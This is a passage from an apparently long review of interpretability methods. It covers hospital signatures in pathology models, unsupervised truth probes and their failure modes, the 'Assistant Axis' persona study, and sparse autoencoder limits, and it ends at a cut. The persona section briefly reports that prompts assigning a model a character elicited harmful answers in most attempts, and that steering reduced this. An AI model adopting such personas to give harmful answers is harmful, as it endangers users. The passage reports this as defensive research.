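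*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) directly compared cancer type with medical centre by training linear classifiers to predict each one. It used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five centres. Each cancer came from a different organ, so identifying the cancer was equivalent to identifying the tissue.

They also defined a *robustness index*, based on the 50 patches whose activations are closest to each patch:

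R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Not every centre supplied every cancer type, but the gaps happen to balance. Randomly chosen neighbours would match on cancer type about 21% of the time and on centre equally often. An index below 1 therefore means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which patches are close together.

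| Model | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.2 |

(The accuracies for Virchow2 are for a shortened version of its activations.)

Virchow2 was the only one of the ten foundation models with an index above 1. Even for Virchow2, a linear classifier identified the centre more accurately than the cancer type, so the ranking of the two depends on the measure. The accuracy comparison also somewhat favours the centre because, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, some patches may not contain enough information to identify the tissue, whereas staining affects the whole slide.

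The true imbalance between different slides may be larger than the index suggests. Each slide contributed ten patches, which share both a cancer type and a centre. Patches from the same slide add equally to the top and bottom of the fraction, and this pulls the index towards 1.

The centre also affected which mistakes classifiers made when using the models. For errors involving breast and colon cancer, de Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to choose the wrong type. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with 20% by chance. They also found signs of the same problem in linear classifiers, which tended to fail on the same patches, but this evidence is weaker because some patches may be difficult for any classifier.

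### From hospital signatures to wrong diagnoses

A hospital signature does not necessarily cause wrong diagnoses. The foundation model only supplies activations, so the signature's effect on a diagnosis depends on the classifier trained on them.

Kömen and colleagues tested this with the two Dutch hospitals. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, each on 30,000 patches. In the balanced training set, half of each hospital's patches showed tumours. In the other training sets, the first hospital supplied 67%, 83% or all of the tumour patches, and the second supplied the same share of the normal ones. The test set reversed this pattern, with all the normal tissue from the first hospital and all the tumours from the second.

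Accuracy was above 90% when the training data was balanced. It was substantially lower when the hospital predicted the diagnosis 83% of the time, and below chance when the hospital predicted it perfectly. In that last case, the tumour and hospital labels were identical, so the classifiers could have used either feature to fit the training data, but they relied mostly on the hospital. This fits the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that classifiers rely more on high-variance features when several features predict the label.

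The balanced result shows that a classifier can classify a tumour accurately even when the hospital is more prominent in the activations. More recent models were also slightly more robust on the intermediate training sets, although their hospital signatures were easier to decode. How well a probe can decode a nuisance variable is therefore a poor measure of how much harm that variable will do.

The two research groups then collaborated on *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found problems in all 20 models tested. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a participating Berlin research institute, the researchers could identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently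 labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

Real diagnoses usually depend on a whole slide, which contains thousands of patches. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that the effect persists when these patches are combined. Slide-level accuracy fell consistently across models and datasets as the link between hospital and diagnosis in the data grew stronger. The method of combining patches made some difference, with one popular method averaging about 1.2 percentage points better than another.

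### Attempts to remove the signature

The most common correction, stain normalisation, adjusts an image's colours to match a reference. In 2024 experiments by Kömen and colleagues, it reduced how accurately probes identified the hospital, but most still exceeded 97% accuracy on the Dutch slides and 80% on the lung slides. It improved tumour classification after unbalanced training, though accuracy remained below chance in the most extreme case. Normalisation affected distance-based classifiers more than linear probes, which suggests that it removed the largest differences and left smaller ones.

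Another option is to remove the directions that encode the hospital from the activations. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this can work completely, because those directions probably aren't at right angles to the ones that carry biological information. Suppose the tumour and hospital directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Deleting the hospital direction then shortens the tumour direction to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its length, leaving 64% of its variance. If there is little noise, a probe could still identify the tumour accurately from what remains.

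A more serious problem is that hospitals may treat different patients. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers, the average difference between hospitals partly reflects the cancers themselves, and subtracting it removes some of the biological information. De Jong and colleagues also raise this problem. The difference of means has the same weakness.

The PathoROB researchers found that corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of errors but didn't eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB's robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, on a different scale from the earlier index. It also notes that performance dropped across centres even when the PathoROB researchers combined stain normalisation with a correction to the activations.

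Newer work has retrained the models themselves or replaced their representations:

- *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the PathoROB score of every model it tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The scores tended to level off at around 0.9, and the models' ability to group patches by biological class changed comparatively little.
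- *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) builds its representation by way of language. On the Dutch slides, a linear probe identified the hospital 62% of the time, against 99.7% or more for four current image models. Chance was 50%.

A low score from a hospital probe isn't enough to show that the method works, because a representation that discarded everything would also score at chance. The method also has to preserve the biological information, which is why the small changes in the fine-tuning study are important.

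In these models, the hospital is often the dominant variable in how well it can be decoded and how much it affects distances between representations. It also becomes dominant in causal effect when the training data link it to the diagnosis. The hospital is mostly a nuisance variable, but Kömen and colleagues caution that unknown biological differences between patients may account for part of its signature, and a good model should represent those differences.

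The signature was not a complete surprise, because earlier researchers had shown that networks trained directly on slides for a particular diagnosis could exploit it. But de Jong and colleagues trace their study to a t-SNE plot, which places similar activations close together. Although t-SNE uses no labels, the patches clustered by medical centre.

### Timing and fidgeting in the brain

Neuroscientists have had similar surprises, with "dominant" meaning the largest share of variance. Research on the motor cortex has largely concerned how activity differs between movements, such as reaches in different directions. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016), in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, found that the largest component of activity in two monkeys was nearly identical for every reach. It carried almost no information about which movement the monkey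 would make, but it was clearly signal, because it predicted when the monkey would move and accounted for most of the variation in reaction time. A theoretical model had suggested such a component, and earlier researchers had noticed a response common to all directions, but such responses could easily seem unspecific and of secondary interest. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, filmed mice as they reported the position of sounds or lights. Movements that the task didn't require, such as whisking, predicted 38.3% of the variance in activity across the cortex, compared with 17.6% for all the task variables together. Counting only what each group added to the other variables, the figures were 17.8% and 2.9%. Neuroscientists had often treated this variation as noise. It gets in the way of studying decisions, but it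 reflects real brain activity and may be signal for other purposes. The size of the effect varies, however. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports a much weaker one, and *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* reports movement signals across the brain, with different strengths in different areas.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

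Counting published cases like these could greatly underestimate how often analysts miss a leading variable, because if nobody checks, there is no paper about it. It could also overestimate how often this happens, because a team that checks and finds the expected variable ranked first has a much less interesting result to publish. We can't tell which bias is larger without knowing how many people checked.

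PathoROB tested 20 pathology models for hospital signatures, because earlier studies had already found them, and it found problems in all 20. This result shows that a known problem is widespread among pathology models. It comes closest to a rate, but it doesn't measure how often an unknown variable dominates a network.

The published cases probably also favour variables that are easy to record. Sequencing a fragment reveals its length, public slide collections list the source of each slide, and experimenters can film a mouse. Without the list of sources, the t-SNE plot of tissue patches would have shown the same clusters, but the researchers would have found it much harder to tell what they were.

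## Can principal components and clustering find the main axis without labels?

The t-SNE plot grouped tissue patches by hospital without using any labels. This suggests that researchers could avoid overlooking a main variable by using a method such as PCA or clustering to find the largest differences among the activations before interpreting them. Researchers have examined this idea closely when looking for how models represent truth, where labels are a particular problem because people can label only the statements they know to be true or false.

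### Contrast-consistent search

The method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction that obeys the logic of truth. It starts from their "Yes" and "No" contrast pairs, with each group's average activation subtracted, and trains a probe that gives each version of a question a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ is the number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the number for the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

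(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since one of the two should be false and so have a probability near 0. Both terms are necessary because a probe could minimize either one alone with a constant output. Always outputting 0.5 reduces the first term to 0 but leaves a loss of 0.25 from the second, while always outputting 0 reduces the second to 0 but leaves a loss of 1 from the first. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 for a statement and its negation would have a total loss of only 0.05.

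The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels only to choose the orientation, picking whichever gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to be half "Yes" and half "No", and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to answer wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of the answers given by UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the direction CCS found did not simply represent the answer the model was about to give.

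Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy the two conditions. A film review's length or topic, for example, doesn't satisfy them because it is the same in both members of a pair.

### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the conditions do not single out truth. Take any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether the question mentions an animal, with h = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

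p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

For "Are cats mammals?" this probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version. For a question about arithmetic, it outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. But the probe answers "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to every other question, regardless of the correct answer.

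A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. Given any set of answers, we can make a probe produce them by replacing both its outputs p with 1 − p wherever it disagrees. This leaves the loss exactly the same if the confidence term is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. A low loss therefore can't be evidence that a probe has found truth.

The theorems apply to functions in general, but CCS normally trains a linear probe. The probe has to give different outputs for two versions of the same question, so a direction for h alone isn't enough. Let w be +1 for the "Yes" version and −1 for the "No" version, and recode h as +1 or −1. The probe then needs a direction for the product w × h. Truth is also a product of this kind. If a is +1 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", a version is true when w × a = +1. So CCS can find any property of the question that the model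 has multiplied by the answer word and stored along a direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show whether models store such products or whether training would find them, so they also ran experiments.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

They used three language models: T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and the larger Chinchilla 70B, from 2022. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In each contrast pair, one prompt ended with "positive" and the other with "negative". In the modified version, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both prompts in a pair got the same word, which had nothing to do with the review.

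Besides CCS, they tried PCA on the difference between the two activations in each pair, sorting the reviews by whether their score on the first component was positive or negative. They also tried k-means, which divides the differences into two groups of nearby points. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed sets the probe's starting weights.

Without the added words "Banana" and "Shed", PCA, k-means and CCS all sorted reviews by sentiment with high accuracy, using Chinchilla's activations. With the words added, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by which word had been added. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the sentiment labels still worked well, so the activations still encoded sentiment.

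In the next, less artificial experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS did so more consistently than it had found the random words.

The effect varied between models and datasets. The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before it displaced the correct answer. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the first component in Chinchilla still matched the correct answer, and the second matched "Banana" or "Shed". In T5-11B, none of the unsupervised methods could identify the topic even without a distraction, although a probe trained with labels could.

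These experiments show that the methods can't be trusted to find truth, but they are fairly good evidence that PCA can find a main variable that nobody has labelled. An analyst who didn't know about the added words would have seen two clusters of film reviews, read a few from each, and noticed the difference at once. A sentiment probe trained on the same activations would not have revealed this difference.

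### Why a random word survives the subtraction

It may seem odd that PCA found the added word at all, since the word is identical in both members of each pair and subtracting one activation from the other should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by way of products. Let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", let w now be +1 for the version that ends in "positive", and let a be +1 if the review really is positive. In a simplified form of their argument, the activation is

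w·u + a·s + b·r + wa·t + wb·v,

where u, s, r, t and v are directions. Subtracting the "negative" version from the "positive" one cancels a·s and b·r, however large they are, and leaves 2(u + a·t + b·v). Subtracting the average difference removes u, which leaves 2(a·t + b·v). PCA then finds whichever of t and v is longer. If they are at right angles and v is twice as long as t, the added word accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the remaining variance. The first component sorts the reviews perfectly by added word and is right about sentiment half the time.

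This requires the model to represent the product of the answer word and the added word, which has no obvious use. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence from Samuel Marks that language models do represent such combinations of unrelated features. With Alice, the product simply represents whether the last word matches her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results can't distinguish a direction for Alice's opinion from one that only encodes whether two words in the prompt are the same.

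Laurito and colleagues also explain why CCS and PCA usually agree. If X and Y are the positions of a pair's two members along some direction, both with an average of zero, then

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term increases the total when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. Directions with high variance in the differences therefore tend to have a low CCS loss.

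The agreement isn't exact, because a CCS probe can use large weights to amplify a faint direction. If several directions can bring the loss near zero, the starting weights may determine which one training finds, which would explain why the probes in the "Banana" experiment split into two groups. In practice, the CCS loss makes little difference. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation, based on the original experiments, that PCA on contrast pairs was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. The result depends mostly on the pairs, and the analyst chose what the members of each pair would share.

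### Removing the distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method with *cluster normalisation*. They average the two activations in each pair, which leaves a·s + b·r in the formula above. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, and they subtract the averages separately within each group. If the algorithm separates the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, b is constant within each group, so the subtraction removes b·v and leaves only truth.

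The experiments used Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model, with random words and Alice's opinion. They also used a set of true and false claims, many based on common misconceptions, with a plain prompt that added no distraction.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion | Claims, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on pairs, ordinary normalisation | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PCA on pairs, cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
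| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The repair clearly works for random words. The results for Alice are harder to interpret. CCS improved a lot, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to removing her opinion, but they also found that her opinion had influenced only a few of the original Mistral probes. Most had failed in some other way. The distractions were generally weaker in their models than in those Farquhar and colleagues tested.

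The method also depends on the term a·s being small. A model processes the whole review before the final "positive" or "negative", so it could easily represent the sentiment in a way that both versions share. If that made the algorithm group reviews by sentiment, the normalisation would delete the feature the analyst wanted. Laurito and colleagues say that the averages don't seem to contain this information in practice, but that the assumption needs more testing.

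Cluster normalisation did not make PCA less sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt told the model to interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths, PCA's accuracy on the claims rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without clustering. The labelled probe scored 0.81 under both prompts, so the truth of a claim was equally decodable in both cases, and the instruction changed only how prominent it was. An analyst who used only PCA could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the instruction had improved the model's knowledge.

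Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain even if better methods remove every irrelevant word. To predict text by many kinds of people, a language model benefits from representing what different groups and characters believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. A method that searches for consistent beliefs may therefore find those of a group or character rather than the model's own. The labelled factuality probes that Lampinen and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 in 2026 also reversed during role play, so it isn't clear that newer models avoid this problem.

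### The Assistant Axis

CCS looks for a particular variable without labels. Analysts can also run PCA without any target, to find the direction along which activations vary most. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* to study how a chatbot's activations vary between the characters it plays, and where the normal assistant lies among them. Developers train a chatbot to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can also answer as a pirate or a ghost if a user asks.

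They used another language model to help write a list of 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a hive mind. For each character, they asked three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) the same 240 questions under five instructions to play the part, which gave 1,200 answers per character from each model. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of the acceptable answers. This gave one or two vectors for each character they kept, and they ran PCA on these vectors.

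The table shows the characters closest to each end of the first two components.

| Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard to engineer, analyst, researcher | Chef, bartender, playwright to synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster to evaluator, examiner, reviewer | Swarm, hive, egregore to procrastinator, amateur, teenager |
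| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith to interpreter, tutor, evaluator | Avatar, egregore, swarm to teenager, amateur, fool |

The order of the characters along the first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models agreed less on later components. Lu and colleagues then placed each model's normal behaviour, without any character, on the same axes. With the two most extreme characters on each component set at 0 and 1, the normal behaviour was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. They concluded that the first component roughly measures how much a character resembles the assistant.

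Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 components to account for 70% of the variance between characters. The first component must therefore account for at least 17.5% in the model with 4 and at least 3.7% in the model with 19, though the true shares could be much higher. In ordinary chatbot conversations, the components of this "persona space" together accounted for 19.4–33.6% of the variance, so the first alone accounts for less. Lu and colleagues suggest that most of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers. The first component is therefore the main difference between characters, but not the main dimension of the models' activations.

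### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues used a related direction, the *Assistant Axis*, for most of their experiments. It is a difference of means, the average activation during normal behaviour minus the average over characters that the model fully adopted. Its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. They recommend it over the first component for other models, because the first component might not have the same meaning in them.

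They steered the models by adding this direction to the activations or subtracting it. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim to be the character in the instructions. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally gave its own name, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

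Steering towards the assistant made the models significantly less likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character to elicit such answers. Without steering, these prompts worked 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the character.

They also developed a gentler intervention, which changes an activation h only if its position along the axis v is below a threshold τ:

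h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 3, this raises an activation of 1 to 3 and leaves an activation of 4 unchanged. Applying it to several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The AI company Anthropic, where three of the five researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so both figures probably overstate the reduction a little.

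The axis clearly has a causal effect, but these experiments don't show that its effect is larger than that of other directions. Lu and colleagues interpreted the other components mainly by looking at which characters were at each end, and say that understanding them better would require steering experiments. The axis also doesn't measure harmfulness, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

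### How much did the list of characters decide?

Each component's share of the variance depends on the inputs, so the first component depends on which characters the researchers include. A list made up almost entirely of professions could easily produce a different first component from the same model.

The way Lu and colleagues built the vectors may also have favoured this result. They separated answers in which the model fully adopted the character from answers in which it showed some of the character's traits but still identified as an AI. A character with at least ten answers of each kind contributed two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". PCA ran on between 377 and 463 vectors, so at least 102 of the 275 characters contributed both. These two vectors differ mainly in how far the model had left its assistant role, which is also what the first component measures. Running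 PCA only on the vectors for fully adopted characters would be a cleaner test.

Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. All three models received the same characters and questions, which could partly explain why they showed the same structure. Anthropic argues that this agreement suggests something general about how language models organise characters. Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical components in Gemma before it was trained as an assistant, but they gave it answers written by the trained version, so the similarity may partly reflect those texts.

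As a better check, the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of the characters. The first component again had assistant-like traits at one end (conscientious, methodical, calm) and traits discouraged in assistants at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter). The result is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of characters, such as ghosts and bards, though the researchers also chose the traits.

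Lu and colleagues accept that their list of characters is probably incomplete, but argue that they must have captured important dimensions because so few components account for most of the variance. That doesn't follow, because needing few components only shows that the chosen characters differ in few ways, and a narrower list would probably have needed even fewer.

In the January 2026 abstract of *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues called the axis the "leading component" of persona space. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, says only that the models have such an axis in their activation space. This omission doesn't retract the earlier claim, but the newer wording fits the evidence better. The steering results would be just as useful if the axis were the fifth component instead of the first.

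### Letting the model supply the variation

One way to avoid writing a list is to use the variation in a model's own answers. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, gave a model the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness in its word choice for the answers to differ. They averaged the activations over each answer, ran PCA on the 30 averages and kept the top two components. To interpret each component, they pushed the model's activations in both directions along it and asked another language model to describe the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

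The researchers compared these labels with the stylistic controls people said they would want for the same 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched something people had asked for. The top two components usually had similar labels when the researchers repeated the sampling, with a rediscovery rate of 82.5%. PCA on a numerical summary of the texts, without the model's activations, achieved only 38.4% and tended to find differences in length and vocabulary.

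The result was much worse for an early DeepSeek model, at 35.3%. Mallavarapu and Gu say that structure and formatting dominated its top two components, and conclude that the model entangles style with structure. They also mention the simpler possibility that style appears in lower-ranked components. In that case, PCA worked as intended, because the answers varied mainly in format and the top components captured that variation.

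The successful results also need some caution. Mallavarapu and Gu instructed the labelling model to name a stylistic difference and not to mention the subject matter, so a component that separated answers about cats from answers about dogs would still have received a stylistic label. They also counted a label as a match if it was merely similar in meaning to a request, and the scores of 35–38% for the two weakest cases suggest that some matches are easy to get. They did not control for length or formatting, so some of the "stylistic" components may partly measure these.

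The analyst therefore still chooses the prompt and decides what kind of name a component can have, although the model determines how its answers vary. The method can only find variation among answers to that one prompt. A variable that depends on who is asking, for instance, would stay constant across all 30 answers and could not appear in any component.

### When a component is not a feature

With all of these methods, the first component is the direction in which the chosen inputs vary most, after any subtraction the analyst has made. It can reveal a variable that nobody named, if that variable differs between those inputs. But it may not correspond to any single variable, because PCA requires its components to be at right angles even if the features aren't.

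Suppose a model stores two independent features of equal strength along directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first principal component lies halfway between the two directions and has 80% of the variance, and the second lies along their difference and has 20%. Inputs at one end of the first component have both features and those at the other end have neither, so an analyst would probably look for one name for the combination. If the directions were at right angles instead, every axis in their plane would have the same variance, and sampling noise would determine which perpendicular pair PCA returned.

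## Do sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose an axis?

PCA merged the two features in the last example because its directions have to be at right angles. It also can't return more directions than an activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions that can meet at any angle and far outnumber the dimensions, but it is trained to use only a few of them for each activation. If each of the two features sometimes appears without the other, an SAE can in principle give each its own direction, without anyone having to name either feature first.

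### From activation to labelled entry

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of codes f, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

W_enc and b_enc are learned, and σ sets negative codes to zero (some versions also remove small positive ones). A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its code and adds up the results:

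x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and b_dec is a learned constant. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768 numbers per activation. Their largest SAE had 98,304 dictionary entries and used about 44 of them for a typical token.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on activations from a large collection of text to minimise

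‖x − x̂‖² + L(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight, L. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by halving every code and doubling the length of every direction.

The result is a long list of unnamed directions. To name one, researchers look at the texts for which its code is high. Most dictionaries are too large for researchers to do this by hand, so they usually show a language model some texts with high codes and some with low codes and ask what the high-code texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to check the answer. A language model marks which texts contain the proposed concept, and the researchers measure how well these marks agree with the codes.

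### Which features earn an entry

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation whenever it is present, and no other feature overlaps with it. If an entry points in exactly this direction and has code z, the loss on an input with the feature is

(a − z)² + Lz.

This is smallest when z = a − L/2, so the penalty makes the code slightly too small. The loss is then La − L²/4, compared with a² if the dictionary has no such entry. The difference is (a − L/2)². If the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, the entry reduces the average loss by

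p(a − L/2)².

When a is below L/2, the best code is zero and the SAE drops the feature. The table shows four features with L = 1.

| Size a | Share of inputs p | Variance, p(1 − p)a² | Value of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

Apart from the penalty, an entry's value closely follows the feature's variance. This is expected, because an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder has the same best solution as PCA, as Peng and colleagues note. The formula does not depend on what the model does with the feature, so the SAE would drop the feature of size 0.5 even if the model's answer depended entirely on it.

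Newer variants drop faint features differently. A top-k SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest codes for each input. The codes no longer shrink, so an isolated feature's entry is worth pa², and there is no fixed minimum size for a feature. But a faint feature is dropped when at least k stronger ones are present in the same input. If k is 2, a feature of size 0.5 is kept beside one of size 5, but not beside two of sizes 5 and 3. A BatchTopK SAE keeps k codes per input on average, so it can keep more for some inputs than for others.

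A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, and its loss includes a fixed penalty L for each active entry, regardless of the size of its code. An entry for an isolated feature of size a that is active with probability p lowers the loss by p(a² − L), so the SAE drops features smaller than √L. All these variants still measure error by distance in activation space, so, like PCA, they favor features with high variance.

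### The unexplained remainder

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Gao and colleagues found that it levels off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the remaining error in SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B.

Engels and colleagues recorded about 247,000 activations and tried to predict each error, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear function. Depending on the SAE, this explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They checked that the function was not just correcting codes that were too small. A linear function also explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

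In the middle layers, enlarging the dictionary while keeping the number of active entries fixed barely changed the rest of the error, which is the share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear function could explain. Engels and colleagues suggest that this part may not consist of linear features that a larger SAE would learn.

To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the part that a linear function couldn't predict left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE. Its entries were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable than the other's. These differences fit their suggestion but are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind.

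The remainder affects the model's predictions, which get worse when researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction. Engels and colleagues added the two parts of the error back separately, and each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. An analyst who examines only the dictionary therefore ignores something the model uses, or at least something whose removal makes its predictions worse.

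A single strong feature is unlikely to be missing from an SAE's dictionary, since an entry for it would greatly reduce the loss, but many weak features could be missing. For example, 1,000 independent directions that are all active on every input, each with a variance of 0.1, have a combined variance of 100. An SAE that can use only 44 entries at a time can't reconstruct most of that variation, even if that variation makes up much of the total. PCA would not rank these directions highly either, because each has little variance.

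### Different sizes give different dictionaries

If SAEs found a model's true features, a larger SAE's dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one's, plus some rarer features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving dictionary entries between SAEs of different sizes. If adding an entry from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstructions, the entry must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstructions get worse, the smaller SAE probably already had that information, and the new entry duplicates it.

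They found both cases. When they went from 768 to 1,536 entries on GPT-2, 657 of the larger SAE's entries had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this entry was active, the average error was 3.29 for the smaller SAE and 2.52 for the larger one. On other inputs, the averages were 2.70 and 2.23.

Many other entries in the larger dictionaries only divided up information that the smaller ones already had. In earlier work, an entry for base64 text, which encodes data as ordinary characters, had split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. Other entries combined several from the smaller dictionary because of the sparsity penalty.

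Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, each with size 1. A dictionary with an entry for each colour and each shape represents a blue square with two codes of about 1, which add 2L to the loss. A single entry for "blue square" points halfway between the two directions and needs one code of about √2, which adds 1.41L. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations therefore has a lower loss than one with the six original features, even though it describes the model less simply.

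This can hide a main variable. With nine entries for coloured shapes, no entry stands for colour itself, even if colour accounts for most of the variance. An analyst who ranked the entries would see nine minor features and would have to notice that they fell into three groups. Fragment length in the Pleiades study was also spread over at least nine entries, but Goodfire's researchers recognised what the entries had in common.

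Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" from entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the entries used to rebuild a direction picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time.

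This shows that many entries aren't basic units, but it doesn't show that they are only sums of simpler ones. The second SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the directions, and the four wrong options in the test were random, so a vague description could often be enough to pick out the right one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

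### Plain probes do better on named concepts

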